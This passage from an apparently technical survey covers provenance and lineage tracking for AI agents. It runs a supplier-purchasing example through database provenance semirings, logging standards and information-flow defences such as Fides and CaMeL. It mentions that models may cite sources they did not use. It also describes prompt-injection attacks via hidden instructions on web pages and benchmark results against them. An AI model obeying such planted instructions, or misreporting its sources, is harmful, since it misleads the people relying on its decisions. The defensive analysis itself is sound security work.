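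Under the survey's definition of Invalidate, an artifact stays in the record but no longer counts as support for anything, much as in a quarantine. PROV has a relation with nearly the same name, but it marks the end of an entity's existence.

### How anyone knows that a link exists

The survey also classifies each link by where it came from. A link is *instrumented* if the software that runs the agent logged it as it happened, *inferred* if a person or another program worked it out afterwards, and *declared* if the agent reported it.

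Use and Generate are always instrumented, since the software handles each step's inputs and outputs. Update is instrumented if the memory store tracks versions, and Trigger is instrumented when the software itself reacts to an event, for example by retrying after an error. Depend-on is always inferred. A log can show that the model received S1 before it placed the order, but finding out whether S1 made a difference requires another method, such as rerunning the step without it. Support, Contradict and Invalidate require somebody to read and compare the contents, unless the agent simply asserts them.

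A citation is a declared link. If S1 cited the registry entry, that would show only what the model wrote. The model might have based its recommendation on the cost in C1 and added the registry citation because it looked authoritative. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a memory it never mentions. They also treat a model's stated reasoning as text it produced rather than an observation of how it reached the answer. With the 3D printer, too, an engineer who asks for the reasons behind a decision gets only the explanation in the model's response.

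A citation can also fail as evidence. The survey defines a *citation error* as a case where the agent claims support and a reviewer finds none, and an *attribution gap* as a case where the reviewer finds support that the agent didn't cite. To count either, you need to store the agent's claims and the reviewer's judgments as different types of link, so that you can see where they disagree.

Reviewers may also disagree about how strongly a source must back a claim to count as support, and the survey leaves that threshold to each project. Links of this kind are therefore judgments, and a record that mixes them with logged facts will be more reliable in some places than in others. That is a good reason to store each link's origin with the link. The section on trusting the record covers the separate problem of whether anyone could have edited the log afterwards.

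A forward trace is safest when it starts with the logged links. These record every artifact that the software passed to a step, including those that made no difference, so the affected set will be too large. Inferred links can then help decide which artifacts to check first. Following only the agent's own citations would be much riskier, because the trace would miss every influence the model did not cite.

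### How much detail

Records also differ in how finely they divide things. Here is what each level would put in doubt if the defect rate on D1 were false:

| Level | What the record links | What is in doubt besides D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Everything that went in with everything that came out | All seven artifacts the run made |
| Step | The artifacts each step received with those it produced | E1, E2, C1, S1, M1, O1 |
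| Parameter | Individual values | E1, C1, S1, M1, O1 |
| Claim | Individual statements | The same five, but in S1 only the cost and the recommendation |

In this small example, the run-level record does almost as well as the step-level one because it adds only E3. But if the agent had chosen suppliers for 200 parts in a single run, one false page would put all 200 choices in doubt under the run-level record.

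The parameter-level record excludes E2 because the certificate and the defect rate are separate values on the page. Excluding E2 is correct if the error was a typo, but if X lied, an engineer should trace at the step level instead. A detailed record allows either approach, because the engineer can ignore detail but can't add it later.

However, Wang and colleagues list several drawbacks of detailed records, including storage, complexity, exposure of private data and the work of labelling. They also argue that finer logging often helps less than people expect. Logging every token would still not show whether a step depended on an artifact or whether a source supports a claim. For an agent with tools and a memory, they recommend step-level logs and suggest putting the remaining resources into ways to rerun steps and careful human review.

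Elsewhere, the survey says that agents with tools need parameter-level records. Both recommendations can be followed if these finer records cover only the values that matter most, such as the supplier's name and the quantity in an order. The calculation of C1 is also easy to record in detail, because ordinary code handles it and its inputs already have names. A value-by-value record of what happened inside the model call that wrote S1 would be guesswork.

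### What ordinary logs leave out

Many firms already collect some of this. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for monitoring software that runs across several machines. It records each operation as a *span*, with a start, an end and a link to the larger operation it belongs to. The spans from one request form a *trace*. The version of its AI conventions on its own site requires every model call to record the type of operation and the provider, as well as the requested model and the seed where available. It recommends recording the exact model that replied, the temperature and the number of tokens.

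Recording the prompt, response, system instructions and retrieved documents is optional, and a developer has to switch it on. According to the conventions, prompts and responses are likely to contain sensitive information, and software may shorten them. When retrieval logging is on, the record for each document needs only an identifier and a relevance score. The fields for model calls and retrievals include no content hash or list of parent artifacts.

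With the default settings, the trace of the purchasing run would show when the agent called a model, how many tokens went in and how long the call took. It wouldn't include the text of S1. It also wouldn't show that M1 came from S1, unless the developer had added a field for that. The link between spans doesn't provide this information, because it only shows that one operation took place within another.

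These fields may change. The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository still had no official release on 21 August, according to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026).

Data catalogues have almost the opposite strengths. Many of them support OpenLineage, an open standard for collecting reports from data-processing jobs. Each report identifies a job, a particular run, and the datasets that the run read and wrote. A catalogue can use these reports to map how tables across a firm feed into one another, in some cases down to single columns. For the purchasing agent, the map might show that a job read the price table and added a row to the orders table. It would omit the prompt, and it would also omit D1 unless somebody had registered that web page as a dataset.

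A firm could use both standards and connect them with shared identifiers, though neither standard requires this. If the model call, the memory note and the row in the orders table all carried the same run and artifact numbers, an engineer could go from one system to the other.

### Rebuilding the graph from a log

Often bad data turns up before anyone has recorded what depended on what. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) try to recover these links from the ordinary log of an agent's tool calls. The log lists calls in time order, which is a poor guide to dependence. A call may use a result from many steps earlier, and consecutive calls may be unrelated.

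The system first collects identifying strings from each tool's response, such as file names, web addresses and record numbers. If one of these appears exactly in the arguments of a later call, the system links the earlier result to that call. It then looks for weaker signs of a link, such as a shared value, search term or column name, and stores these only as candidates. Finally, a language model suggests changes to the draft graph. The software rejects any change that refers to something that doesn't exist or would have a later step affect an earlier one. The finished graph keeps exact links, candidates and the model's edits separate, so a reader can decide how much to trust each.

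In one demonstration, Wu and colleagues used the log of an agent working on a physics problem. The graph showed that the agent calculated one constant from several separate quantities, used it in two further calculations, and then combined the results. Related steps like these could be far apart in the log. The system can also merge the graphs of several runs of the same task, so a reader can see where one run took a detour.

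In the purchasing example, this method would probably recover the early links well and the later ones badly. The address of D1 appears in both the search results and the call that fetched the page, so it matches exactly. The defect rate is harder to match because the page might give it as "2%" and the calculation might receive 0.02. The number 40 could occur in dozens of unrelated places. M1 shares only the part and X's name with the documents, as does every other note about buying that part from X. So the links that matter most after an error, those that pass through a summary into memory, are the hardest to recover from text.

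The method's accuracy is still unclear. Wu and colleagues have marked 234 correct links by hand in ten logs as a test set. They call the early results promising but give no figures, and the full evaluation is still under way. No method of this kind can recover text that the log never contained. If the firm had left the optional OpenTelemetry fields off, there would be no responses to search. Rebuilding links is more useful for old runs that nobody prepared for than as a substitute for recording parents at the time.

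### Storing the full prompts

The usual objection to saving every prompt is the storage required. If an agent makes 1,000 model calls with 200 KB of context each, storing the prompts whole takes 200 MB. A million such calls take 200 GB.

Most of this is repetition, because the agent resends the same instructions, tool definitions and earlier messages with each call. If only 8 KB of each prompt is new, the new text from 1,000 calls comes to 8 MB, plus about 0.2 MB for the context that the first call started with. To avoid storing the repeated text, the software cuts each prompt into its natural pieces, such as messages or documents, and saves each piece once under its content hash. The record of a call then needs only the ordered list of hashes. With 50 pieces per prompt and 32 bytes per hash, the lists for all 1,000 calls add 1.6 MB. The total is about 10 MB, a twentieth of the original,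 and an engineer can still rebuild every prompt exactly.

This saves storage only when the pieces are identical. If the software writes the current time into a long block of instructions, the block gets a new hash with each call and has to be stored again. Keeping the time in a separate piece avoids this. The saving is also much smaller for an agent that reads a large new document at every step.

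These hashes also help with tracing. Identical copies of D1 would have the same hash in every prompt, so searching for that hash would find every model call that received the page, including calls in other runs. The search would miss calls that received only a summary, so the engineer still needs the parent links to find those.

Privacy is a harder problem than size. A store of full prompts would duplicate everything the agents have read, and it would still contain Alice's door code long after her assistant had cleared its memory. A firm could keep only hashes of the sensitive pieces, which would let an engineer confirm that a surviving document is the one the model received. But if X has since changed its page and nobody kept the old version, the engineer can't recover the 2% from the hash.

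## What database lineage can compute

An engineer can follow the links described in the previous section to everything that D1 may have influenced, but the links don't show which of those artifacts would no longer hold without it. For data in tables, database software can often work this out. Researchers developed the methods for *queries*, which build new tables from existing ones using a few exactly defined operations. A *selection* keeps the rows that meet a condition, a *projection* keeps certain columns, a *join* combines matching rows from two tables, and a *union* puts the rows of two tables into one.

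### Lineage

Cui and Widom defined lineage exactly in *Practical Lineage Tracing in Data Warehouses*. A data warehouse collects data from several sources and stores the results of important queries, called *views*. A user who sees an odd row in a view may want to find the source rows that produced it.

For a single operation, the lineage of an output row is the largest set of input rows that produces exactly that row when the operation runs on them alone, and in which every row contributes something to it. For a longer query, one applies this definition step by step back to the original tables.

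In one of the paper's examples, a table links the number 2 to the letter b, and another table gives b the values 3, 5 and 0. A query joins the tables and sums the values above zero, so the result for 2 is 8. The lineage of that result contains the row linking 2 to b and the rows with 3 and 5, but not the row with 0, which the query filtered out.

Cui and Widom's method turns the original query into a second one that retrieves the lineage from the source tables, sometimes using stored intermediate results, so it doesn't need a log of the run. Among the later systems that *TrajectoryDB* (2026) lists, Titian and Smoke capture lineage while a job runs, whereas GProM computes it only on request.

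Suppose we treat the three documents in the purchasing example as source rows. The certificate E2 then has lineage D1 and D2, the cost C1 has D1 and D3, and the summary S1 has all three. D1 appears in every list, so from the lists alone we would have to doubt all three artifacts. The lists don't show that C1 needs D1 while E2 can be derived without it.

### Why and where

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two kinds of provenance for a query's output. *Why-provenance* identifies the source data that had some influence on the output's existence, and *where-provenance* identifies the locations from which the query extracted the output's contents.

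*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference between lineage and why-provenance with a travel website. A query lists the agencies that offer boat tours, with their phone numbers. BayTours offers two boat tours, one to Santa Cruz and one to Monterey. The lineage of its row in the result contains the agency's entry and both tours, although either tour would have been enough to put it on the list. Why-provenance records the alternatives separately as *witnesses*, which are sets of source rows sufficient to produce the output. BayTours has two witnesses, each made up of the agency's entry and one tour.

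Adding an irrelevant row to a witness gives another witness, so a full list could be very long. Why-provenance therefore includes only the witnesses that follow from the structure of the query. A witness is *minimal* if it contains no smaller witness.

E2 has two witnesses, D1 alone and D2 alone. S1 also has two, {D1, D3} and {D1, D2, D3}, but only {D1, D3} is minimal, because D1 supplies both the defect rate and a certificate. Both witnesses for S1 include D1, so S1 has no support without it.

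Where-provenance identifies where a value was copied from. The 2% in E1 comes from the defect rate on D1, and the 40 in E3 comes from the price list. The 40.82 in C1 has no where-provenance, because the agent calculated it. Where-provenance is therefore useful for checking an extracted figure against the page it came from, but not for tracing that figure through a calculation.

Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. On the travel website, an agency's name appears in the table of agencies and the table of tours. Two queries can return the same list but copy the name from different tables, which gives them different where-provenance. But minimal witnesses are the same for any two queries that always give the same results.

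### Joint use multiplies, alternatives add

*Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) represents the provenance of each output row as a polynomial whose variables stand for source rows. A step that needs several inputs together, such as a join, multiplies their polynomials. A union adds them because an output can arise in alternative ways, and a projection does too because dropping a column can make two rows identical. This is called *how-provenance* because the polynomial records how each output came about.

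Here are the formulas for the purchasing example:

```
E1 = D1
E2 = D1 + D2
E3 = D3
C1 = E1 · E3
   = D1 · D3
S1 = C1 · E2 · E3
   = (D1 · D3) · (D1 + D2) · D3
   = D1²·D3² + D1·D2·D3²
```

E2 is a sum because separate extractions found the certificate in D1 and D2, and either source is enough. C1 is a product because the calculation needs both a defect rate and a price. S1 has two terms, one for each source of the certificate. In the first term, D1 is squared because it supplies both the certificate and the defect rate. D3 is squared in both terms because the price list reached S1 directly and also through C1. The note M1 and the order O1 each depend only on S1, so they have the same formula as S1.

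To find out what remains without D1, set it to zero:

| Artifact | Lineage | Witnesses | Polynomial | With D1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2 | D1, D2 | {D1}, {D2} | D1 + D2 | D2 |
| C1 | D1, D3 | {D1, D3} | D1·D3 | 0 |
| S1 | D1, D2, D3 | {D1, D3}, {D1, D2, D3} | D1²·D3² + D1·D2·D3² | 0 |

E2 survives with the registry as its source, while C1 and S1 vanish. If the certificate had required both documents, E2 would have been D1·D2 and would have vanished too. Its ancestors would have been the same in either case, so a list of them isn't enough to determine whether E2 survives.

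Green and colleagues give a similar pair of results from one query. The first has the polynomial 2*r*² + *rs* and the second has 2*s*² + *rs*, so both have the ancestors *r* and *s*. If *s* is unreliable, the first result still has two derivations that use only *r*, but every derivation of the second uses *s*.

The algebra behind these formulas is a *commutative semiring*. It works like ordinary arithmetic without subtraction or division. The order of terms doesn't matter, multiplication distributes over addition, and anything times zero is zero. Green and colleagues prove that the usual rules for rearranging queries hold for labelled tables exactly when the labels obey these laws.

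They also prove that substituting values into the polynomial gives the same answer as labelling the source rows with those values and running the query again. An engineer can therefore save the polynomial and choose the values later, without rerunning the query. Substituting the number of copies of each source row gives the number of copies of the output. For 2*r*² + *rs*, five copies of *r* and one of *s* give 2·25 + 5 = 55 copies of the output.

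Trust scores also work if multiplication means taking the lower score and addition means taking the higher. Suppose the firm gives supplier X's web page a score of 0.3, the registry 0.9 and the price list 0.8. E2 then scores 0.9, because the registry alone is enough to support it, while C1 and S1 both score 0.3. With these scores, the agent could have flagged the order before anyone knew the defect rate was false.

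A variable can also stand for an author instead of a document. If X wrote two websites that both mention the certificate, the two sites can share a variable *x*. The formula is then *x* + *x* = 2*x*, which becomes zero as soon as the firm stops trusting X. The engineer can also split a document into parts, giving the defect rate and the certificate on D1 separate variables, as in a parameter-level record.

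However, setting D1 to zero treats the page as missing rather than corrected. The polynomial for C1 contains no prices or percentages, so somebody still has to recalculate the cost.

### Keeping stored results up to date

*Deletion propagation* means removing a source and working out which results must be removed too. Green and colleagues wanted it for ORCHESTRA, a system in which several organisations share data without a central database. If one organisation withdraws a row, or another stops trusting it, the software has to find the copies and results that no longer have a source. Gatterbauer's course slides, *Principles of scalable data management*, reproduce a figure from Tannen that puts the overhead of ORCHESTRA's provenance graph at about 30%.

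Ordinary databases do a related job, called *incremental view maintenance*, when they update a view without rebuilding all of it, which would be wasteful for a large view after every small change. In the method Cui and Widom describe, the software writes each change to a source table into a separate *delta table*, then queries the delta table to find what has to change in the view. Cui and Widom point out that the stored intermediate results that help with tracing often help with view maintenance too.

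A row may have more than one source, so it can remain valid after one of them is deleted. One way to handle this is to store the number of derivations with each row and remove the row only when that number reaches zero. In the example, E2 and S1 start with two derivations each and C1 with one. Removing D1 leaves E2 with one derivation, so it stays, but C1 and S1 drop to zero and are removed.

Counting breaks down if derivations form a loop. Suppose the memory software keeps a note as long as at least one source supports it. A later run reads M1 and writes a second note, M2. The software then lists M2 as another source for M1:

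```
M1 = S1 + M2
M2 = M1
```

M1 now has infinitely many derivations, because it comes from S1 directly, from S1 by way of M2, and so on around the loop. Green and colleagues note that earlier counting methods for recursive queries never finish in this case. Counting only direct sources finishes but gives the wrong answer. If S1 is withdrawn, M1 and M2 are still each other's sources, so both notes stay even though nothing else supports them.

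*Delete and rederive* avoids this problem. The software first deletes everything it could have derived from the bad datum, then restores whatever it can derive again from what is left. When D1 is removed, it deletes all six descendants, including both notes in the loop. It then restores E2, because D2 supports it, but not M1 or M2, because each would need the other to be restored first. This can take extra work, since the software may delete thousands of sound rows and then restore them. The section on withdrawing and rebuilding stored data covers truth maintenance and *MEMOREPAIR*, which apply similar ideas to beliefs and agent memories.

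Green and colleagues handle loops by treating the formulas as equations, setting every unknown to zero, and evaluating the equations repeatedly. M1 and M2 both stay at zero if S1 is zero, and both become present after a few rounds if S1 is present. Even though the number of derivations may be infinite, this method can still determine whether a note has any support.

Many loops appear because the record treats every version of a note as the same artifact. Giving each version its own entry removes them. M2 then comes from the old version of M1, and the new version of M1 comes from M2, so all the arrows point back in time.

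### Totals and missing results

A polynomial is enough to decide whether a row survives. It is not enough for a sum, because removing one item usually changes a total without deleting it. Suppose the firm has placed three orders with X, for 400, 300 and 500, and its records show a total of 1,200. If the second order turns out to be a duplicate entry, the total should be 900. To calculate this, the software has to keep each amount together with its provenance:

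```
total = 400⊗A + 300⊗B + 500⊗C
```

The symbol ⊗ attaches an amount to the formula for its source, so setting B to zero drops the 300. Mathematicians call this kind of structure a *semimodule*. Computing an average requires the sum and the number of items.

Conditions on totals are harder. If the firm lists every supplier whose orders total more than 1,000, removing B takes X off the list, even though the other two orders are sound. Whether X stays depends on which sources remain and on their amounts. The agent's choice also depended on amounts, because it turned on whether 40.82 was less than 45.

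A bad datum can also keep something out of a result. Suppose the firm lists certified suppliers that have no recall notice, and a false notice excludes supplier Z. A forward trace from the notice misses the error because Z isn't on the list. Some systems handle this by adding *monus*, a limited form of subtraction. The formula for Z becomes its certificate minus the notice, and setting the notice to zero restores Z to the list. The software must keep that formula even while Z is off the list.

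### The cost in a working database

*ProvSQL* (Sen, Maniu and Senellart, 2025) describes an extension that adds these calculations to PostgreSQL, a widely used database system. The extension supports semirings, monus and semimodules. It stores a circuit instead of writing out every polynomial. Each node in the circuit is a source, a sum or a product, and several results can share a node.

A circuit for S1 would multiply C1, E2 and E3, with E2 marked as a sum. This is almost the provenance graph from the first section, with a label added to each artifact to show whether its inputs were joint or alternative. Leaving the formula unexpanded also saves space. If a summary depends on ten facts, each with two independent sources, its formula contains only 20 sources before expansion but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms after.

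Sen and colleagues tested ProvSQL on databases of 1 to 10 gigabytes, using data from TPC-H, a standard benchmark for business queries. A set of 18 queries they wrote themselves took about two to three times as long with provenance tracking as without it. This ratio barely changed as the databases grew. Some TPC-H queries had a higher ratio, though still under four. For one query at one database size, the overhead disappeared because provenance tracking happened to make PostgreSQL run the query in a faster way.

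Aggregates caused the most trouble. One query with eight aggregates ran out of memory on databases larger than 2 gigabytes, on a computer with 64 gigabytes of memory. Only six of the 22 original TPC-H queries ran, partly because ProvSQL doesn't support some nested queries. ProvSQL can run queries that take totals of totals, but Sen and colleagues left them out of the tests because researchers have no clear general definition of their provenance. ProvSQL also can't yet handle PostgreSQL's recursive queries, which create loops.

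ProvSQL covered more queries than GProM, which doesn't support monus and was more likely to run out of memory. GProM was much slower on the queries it could run from the 18-query set, but closer to ProvSQL's speed on some simple benchmark queries.

### When a model call replaces a query

All these methods rely on a definition of what each operation does. A join of two tables, for example, is defined so that each output row needs one row from each table. The software has no comparable definition for a language model.

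The safe formula for a model call is therefore the product of everything in its context. For S1, that includes the instructions, I:

```
S1 = I · C1 · E2 · E3
```

Strictly, the model should have a variable too. It would appear in the formula for everything the model generated, so it would matter only if someone found a fault in that version of the model.

Under this rule, two inputs to the same call never appear as alternatives in the formula. If the agent had put D1 and D2 into one prompt and asked whether X was certified, the formula for E2 would be D1·D2, and removing D1 would also remove E2. The sum D1 + D2 is justified only because the two extractions ran separately, so the call that read the registry never received X's web page. An instruction hidden on D1 therefore couldn't have affected the registry extraction.

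The correct formula also depends on how the results are combined. If ordinary code accepts the certificate when either extraction finds it, the sum is correct. If a model reads both results and decides, the safe formula is a product again. *TOKI* (2026) applies semiring labels to a similar step in agent memory, choosing between contradictory facts. Its operator for settling contradictions writes an audit record, and the labels allow the replaced fact to be recovered.

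A typical agent makes this difficult because it keeps adding tool results to a single context. Once D1 is there, every later call receives it. If the agent read D1 before the price list, even E3 would have D1 as a factor, and removing D1 would remove everything that came after. The formulas for the purchasing example assume that each extraction started with a fresh context containing only its own document. That takes more model calls, and the agent can't notice connections between documents during extraction.

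Before language models existed, database researchers already had to trace data through programs whose workings they did not know. Cui and Widom (2003), in *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations*, use whatever properties of a program they know, and a more general method when they know none. *Learning Lineage Constraints for Data Science Operations* (2025) proposes labelling each function in a programming library with the kinds of lineage link it could produce, and handling unknown operations separately. A model call could, for example, be labelled as producing answers that each depend on only one document, but that label is reliable only if the software sends each document in a separate call.

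### Queries that call a model

Some newer databases can use a language model as an operation in a query. A *semantic filter*, for instance, keeps rows that meet a condition written in plain language, such as "the supplier mentions a safety problem". *Sema* (2026) implements semantic versions of five operations: filtering, projection, joining, sorting and aggregation. These systems restore some of the structure that makes lineage possible. If the database calls the model once per row, a false row can affect only the answer for that row, whatever happens inside the model.

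A semantic join can work the same way. In Sema's basic method, the model checks whether each pair of rows matches. Each match then has a simple formula, the product of its two rows and the instructions. But joining 100 suppliers with 200 certificates would take 20,000 model calls. The basic sorting method also compares rows in pairs, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of rows.

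Many systems save money by putting several rows into one call. *Factorized and Vectorized Execution* (2026) describes this batching as a way to share the cost of instructions that would otherwise be sent with every row. The drawback for lineage is that a row can affect the answers for the others in its batch. If the firm filters 1,000 supplier pages in batches of 20, one false page puts up to 20 answers in doubt instead of one. A page with a hidden instruction, for example, could change the answers for the other 19 suppliers in its batch. A single call that summarizes all the rows has every row as a factor.

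*From Interpretation to Compilation* (2026) proposes instead calling the model once to write a fixed function, which ordinary software then runs on every row. An engineer could read the function and trace its inputs like those of any other code. All the answers would depend on the function, so if the model wrote it after looking at a few sample rows, a bad sample could affect them all. The approach suits tasks with clear rules, such as extracting a percentage from pages with the same layout, but would be less suitable for writing S1.

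### Finding the sources after the answer

Another approach leaves the model call unchanged and tests its answer afterwards. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) presents a system called BLIP that does this. One of its applications is a collection of police use-of-force records covering more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. Journalists want the names of the officers involved and have often had to read dozens of pages to check each answer.

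BLIP looks for a small part of the text from which the same model, asked the same question, gives an equivalent answer. Lin and colleagues call that part *verifiable provenance*. It is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer, and minimal provenance in this sense is close to a minimal witness in a database.

The first test was whether the model could name the sentences behind its answer. Across five datasets, the sentences that GPT-4o-mini chose reproduced the answer 65% of the time on average, compared with 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may do better. The most relevant 10% of the text, found by search, reproduced the answer between 49% and 78% of the time, depending on the dataset.

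Testing every combination of sentences would be impossible for a long document, and removing them one at a time is slow. On documents averaging 9,000 tokens, the one-at-a-time method took over two hours and cost more than 100 times as much as the original question. BLIP instead works in two phases:

1. It divides the text into about 20 blocks and ranks them by relevance. It gives the model the best block, then the best two, and so on until the answer returns. If the answer hasn't returned after about eight blocks, it switches to a binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible cut-off points in the ranking.
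2. It removes sentences from the remaining text, in growing batches if the text is long, and keeps each removal that leaves the answer unchanged. It repeats this until nothing more can go.

In tests on seven datasets, the resulting text always reproduced the answer, at about the cost of asking the original question. Often a model also judges whether two answers are equivalent. The models Lin and colleagues tried for this were right on about 94% of 2,000 test pairs.

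Randomness rarely changed the meaning of an answer when the temperature was zero. Lin and colleagues ran each question 50 times at that setting, and 97% to 99.8% of the answers agreed in meaning, depending on the model and dataset.

A more basic difference from databases is that adding text can change a model's answer. In a query without subtraction or conditions on totals, adding rows never removes an existing result. Lin and colleagues tested whether models behave the same way by adding random sentences from the document to a minimal provenance. The answer stayed the same in 88% to 94% of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, the extra text changed the answer, an effect that a sum of products can't represent.

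BLIP can also look for several minimal provenances, which correspond to the alternatives in a polynomial. If the agent had extracted E2 from a single prompt, BLIP might find that the sentence on X's page and the registry entry were each sufficient alone, in which case the safe product D1·D2 would have been too cautious. This would not show which source the model actually used. Measuring that is a separate problem, which the next section discusses.

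A passage can also reproduce an answer without justifying it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a question about a paper's publication year. The correct year appears in two places that support the answer, but also in the reference list, beside a different paper from the same year. For totals and averages, the smallest text that reproduces the answer may be useless. For example, the number 3 alone has the same average as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

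The purchasing summary could go wrong in the same way. Suppose an engineer removes C1 from the prompt to test whether S1 depends on it. The model still has the prices in E3, 40 for X and 45 for Y, and might recommend X because 40 is lower. The test would suggest that the recommendation doesn't need D1. But the model would have reached the same wrong choice in a different way, by comparing the two prices when only Y's allows for defects.

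## How influence passes through a language model

The safe formula for S1 in the previous section assumes that everything the model received affected its answer, because the provenance record can't show which inputs did. A language model writes its answer one token at a time and calculates each token from everything in the context, including the answer so far. Any word in the prompt may therefore affect any word of the output.

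The output also need not repeat the input. M1, for example, contains neither the defect rate nor any phrase from the web page.

Security software often tracks influence with a *taint label*, a mark of untrusted origin that it copies from inputs to outputs. If the software labels everything the model writes after reading D1, it will mark many artifacts that D1 didn't influence, an error called *over-tainting*. The opposite error, *under-tainting*, occurs if the software labels only outputs that contain words from D1, because it will then miss M1.

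### The same problem in operating systems

Investigators of computer break-ins faced over-tainting long before AI agents existed. An operating system can log every time a program reads a file, writes a file or opens a network connection. After an attack, investigators follow this log backward from a damaged file to the download that caused the damage. This is difficult when a program runs for days, because a browser, for example, may read thousands of pages and save hundreds of files, and the log doesn't show which page led to which file. Investigators then have to assume that each file depends on everything the browser read before saving it, a problem known as *dependence explosion*.

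Suppose a mail server handles 1,000 messages in turn and writes one file for each. Each file could depend on its own message and any earlier one, so there are 1 + 2 + … + 1,000 = 500,500 possible links. Only the 1,000 links between a file and its own message are real.

Lee, Zhang and Xu (2013), in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, reduced the problem by splitting a long-running process into units. Many such programs spend their time in a loop that handles one request per pass. The researchers' system, BEEP, finds these loops in the compiled program and adds code that logs where each pass begins and ends. Investigators can then link a file to the inputs of the unit that wrote it. BEEP also looks for data that one unit leaves in memory for another, for example in a queue. If no message affects another, the mail server's log now gives 1,000 links.

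### One bad read in a long run

An agent's context is like a process that never ends. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps, adds every result to one context and reads D1 at step 10. Every later model call includes the page, so a cautious tracker marks all 190 remaining steps. If the false defect rate affected six of them, 184 of the 190 marks are wrong, and an engineer has almost as many steps to check as with no marks.

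Splitting the run into units helps here too. Suppose the agent works in ten blocks of 20 steps, and each block starts with a fresh context and passes on only a short result. If the agent reads D1 at step 10, the ten steps left in the first block are marked. If two later blocks receive that block's result and pass nothing on, their 40 steps are marked too, for a total of 50.

Handovers between an agent's blocks are harder to deal with than those between a program's units in BEEP. An engineer can inspect a program's memory to see what one unit left for the next. But a model writes the result that passes between blocks, and that result could reflect anything in the first block, so the software has to label all of it.

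Many agents replace old messages with a summary when the context fills up. If that happens at step 80, D1 disappears from the prompt, but the summary may still reflect it. A tracker that checks only whether D1 is in the prompt would stop marking too early.

### Copying labels from input to output

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Fides, an agent system from Microsoft that labels all data and checks the labels before each tool call. The labels form a *lattice*, which means that any two labels have a combined label, called their join, that is at least as restrictive as both. For example, the join of "trusted" and "untrusted" is "untrusted". Another kind of label lists the people who may read the data, and the join contains only the names on both lists. If the buyer and the finance team may read the price list, and the buyer and the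 engineers may read a test report, only the buyer may read a summary of both.

In the purchasing example, D1 is untrusted, so E1, C1 and S1 are too. A rule against placing orders on untrusted data would stop O1. But a single untrusted page also taints the rest of the conversation, so the agent could no longer order anything.

Fides avoids this by hiding such results from the main model:

1. A tool returns D1 with an untrusted label.
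2. The software stores the page under a new name, such as v1, and adds only that name to the conversation, which remains trusted.
3. The model may ask to pass v1 to another tool. The software inserts the page's text, then checks the call against its rules using the page's label.

This is enough for what Costa and colleagues call a *data-independent* task, where the same tool calls are right whatever the data contain, such as forwarding D1 to an engineer. Choosing between X and Y is *data-dependent*, because a different defect rate should lead to a different order. For data-dependent tasks, Fides can have a second model read v1. That model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as a number or yes/no.

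A number can't carry a hidden instruction, so this format would stop a hidden instruction on D1 from reaching the main model. It would not stop the false defect rate, because 2% is a valid number. The firm could treat every number from the second model as safe, but then the wrong order would go out. Or it could keep the number untrusted, and somebody would have to approve each order.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt injection attacks. With suitable rules, Fides stopped every attack in the benchmark. Without rule checks, every design tested, including Fides, was vulnerable to some attacks. With the rules enforced, Fides completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, Fides's mechanism for hiding data reduced performance by 6.3% compared with the basic agent.

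These results concern planted instructions, and a label of origin is much less useful against honest errors. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent wrote to its own memory store with no attacker present. Every false record the agent wrote after the first step was an honest error based on what it had read, yet the share of false records reached 99%. A system that trusted whatever its own agent wrote would have labelled all of those records as trusted.

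### Moving the plan out of the model

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), goes further by fixing the plan before the agent reads any untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes how CaMeL works. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs it and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from a document, a second model extracts it, but that model can't send instructions back to the first.

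For the purchasing example, the plan might look like this:

```
rate   = extract(page_X, "defect rate")      sources: D1
prices = extract(price_list, "prices")       sources: D3
cost   = prices.X / (1 - rate)               sources: D1, D3
if cost < prices.Y:
    order("X")
else:
    order("Y")
```

The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool's name, its arguments and their tags, then allows or refuses the call. The tags matter because a hostile document can't add a step to the fixed plan, but it could still supply a false address for a step that sends an email.

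Because the calculation is ordinary code, the record for C1 is as exact as a database's. The order is harder to trace because the argument "X" comes from the plan itself, so its tag contains no untrusted source. D1 affected the order only by deciding which branch ran. Programmers call this an *implicit flow*, and a tracker can catch it by adding the condition's sources to the tags of everything inside the branch.

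Python makes such tracking harder. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists exceptions among several Python features that prevent strong guarantees about information flow. An exception lets an error in one line send the program to a different part of the code. The paper recommends a purpose-built language instead.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing tasks about as well as before. The approach suits jobs whose steps can be listed in advance better than open-ended research, where each page may determine what to look for next. It also doesn't show how influence passed through the calls that remain. If a model writes summary S1 from three inputs, the summary's tag still lists the sources of all three.

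### Dropping labels that made no difference

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to shorten such lists in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*. According to *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), the method copies only the labels of inputs that it estimates influenced the output.

Suppose the agent puts D1 and D2 into one prompt and asks whether X has a certificate. The software can check how probable the same answer is with D2 alone. If it is about as probable as with both, the output can have the registry's label. The software would keep D1's label on the defect rate, because D2 doesn't include that rate.

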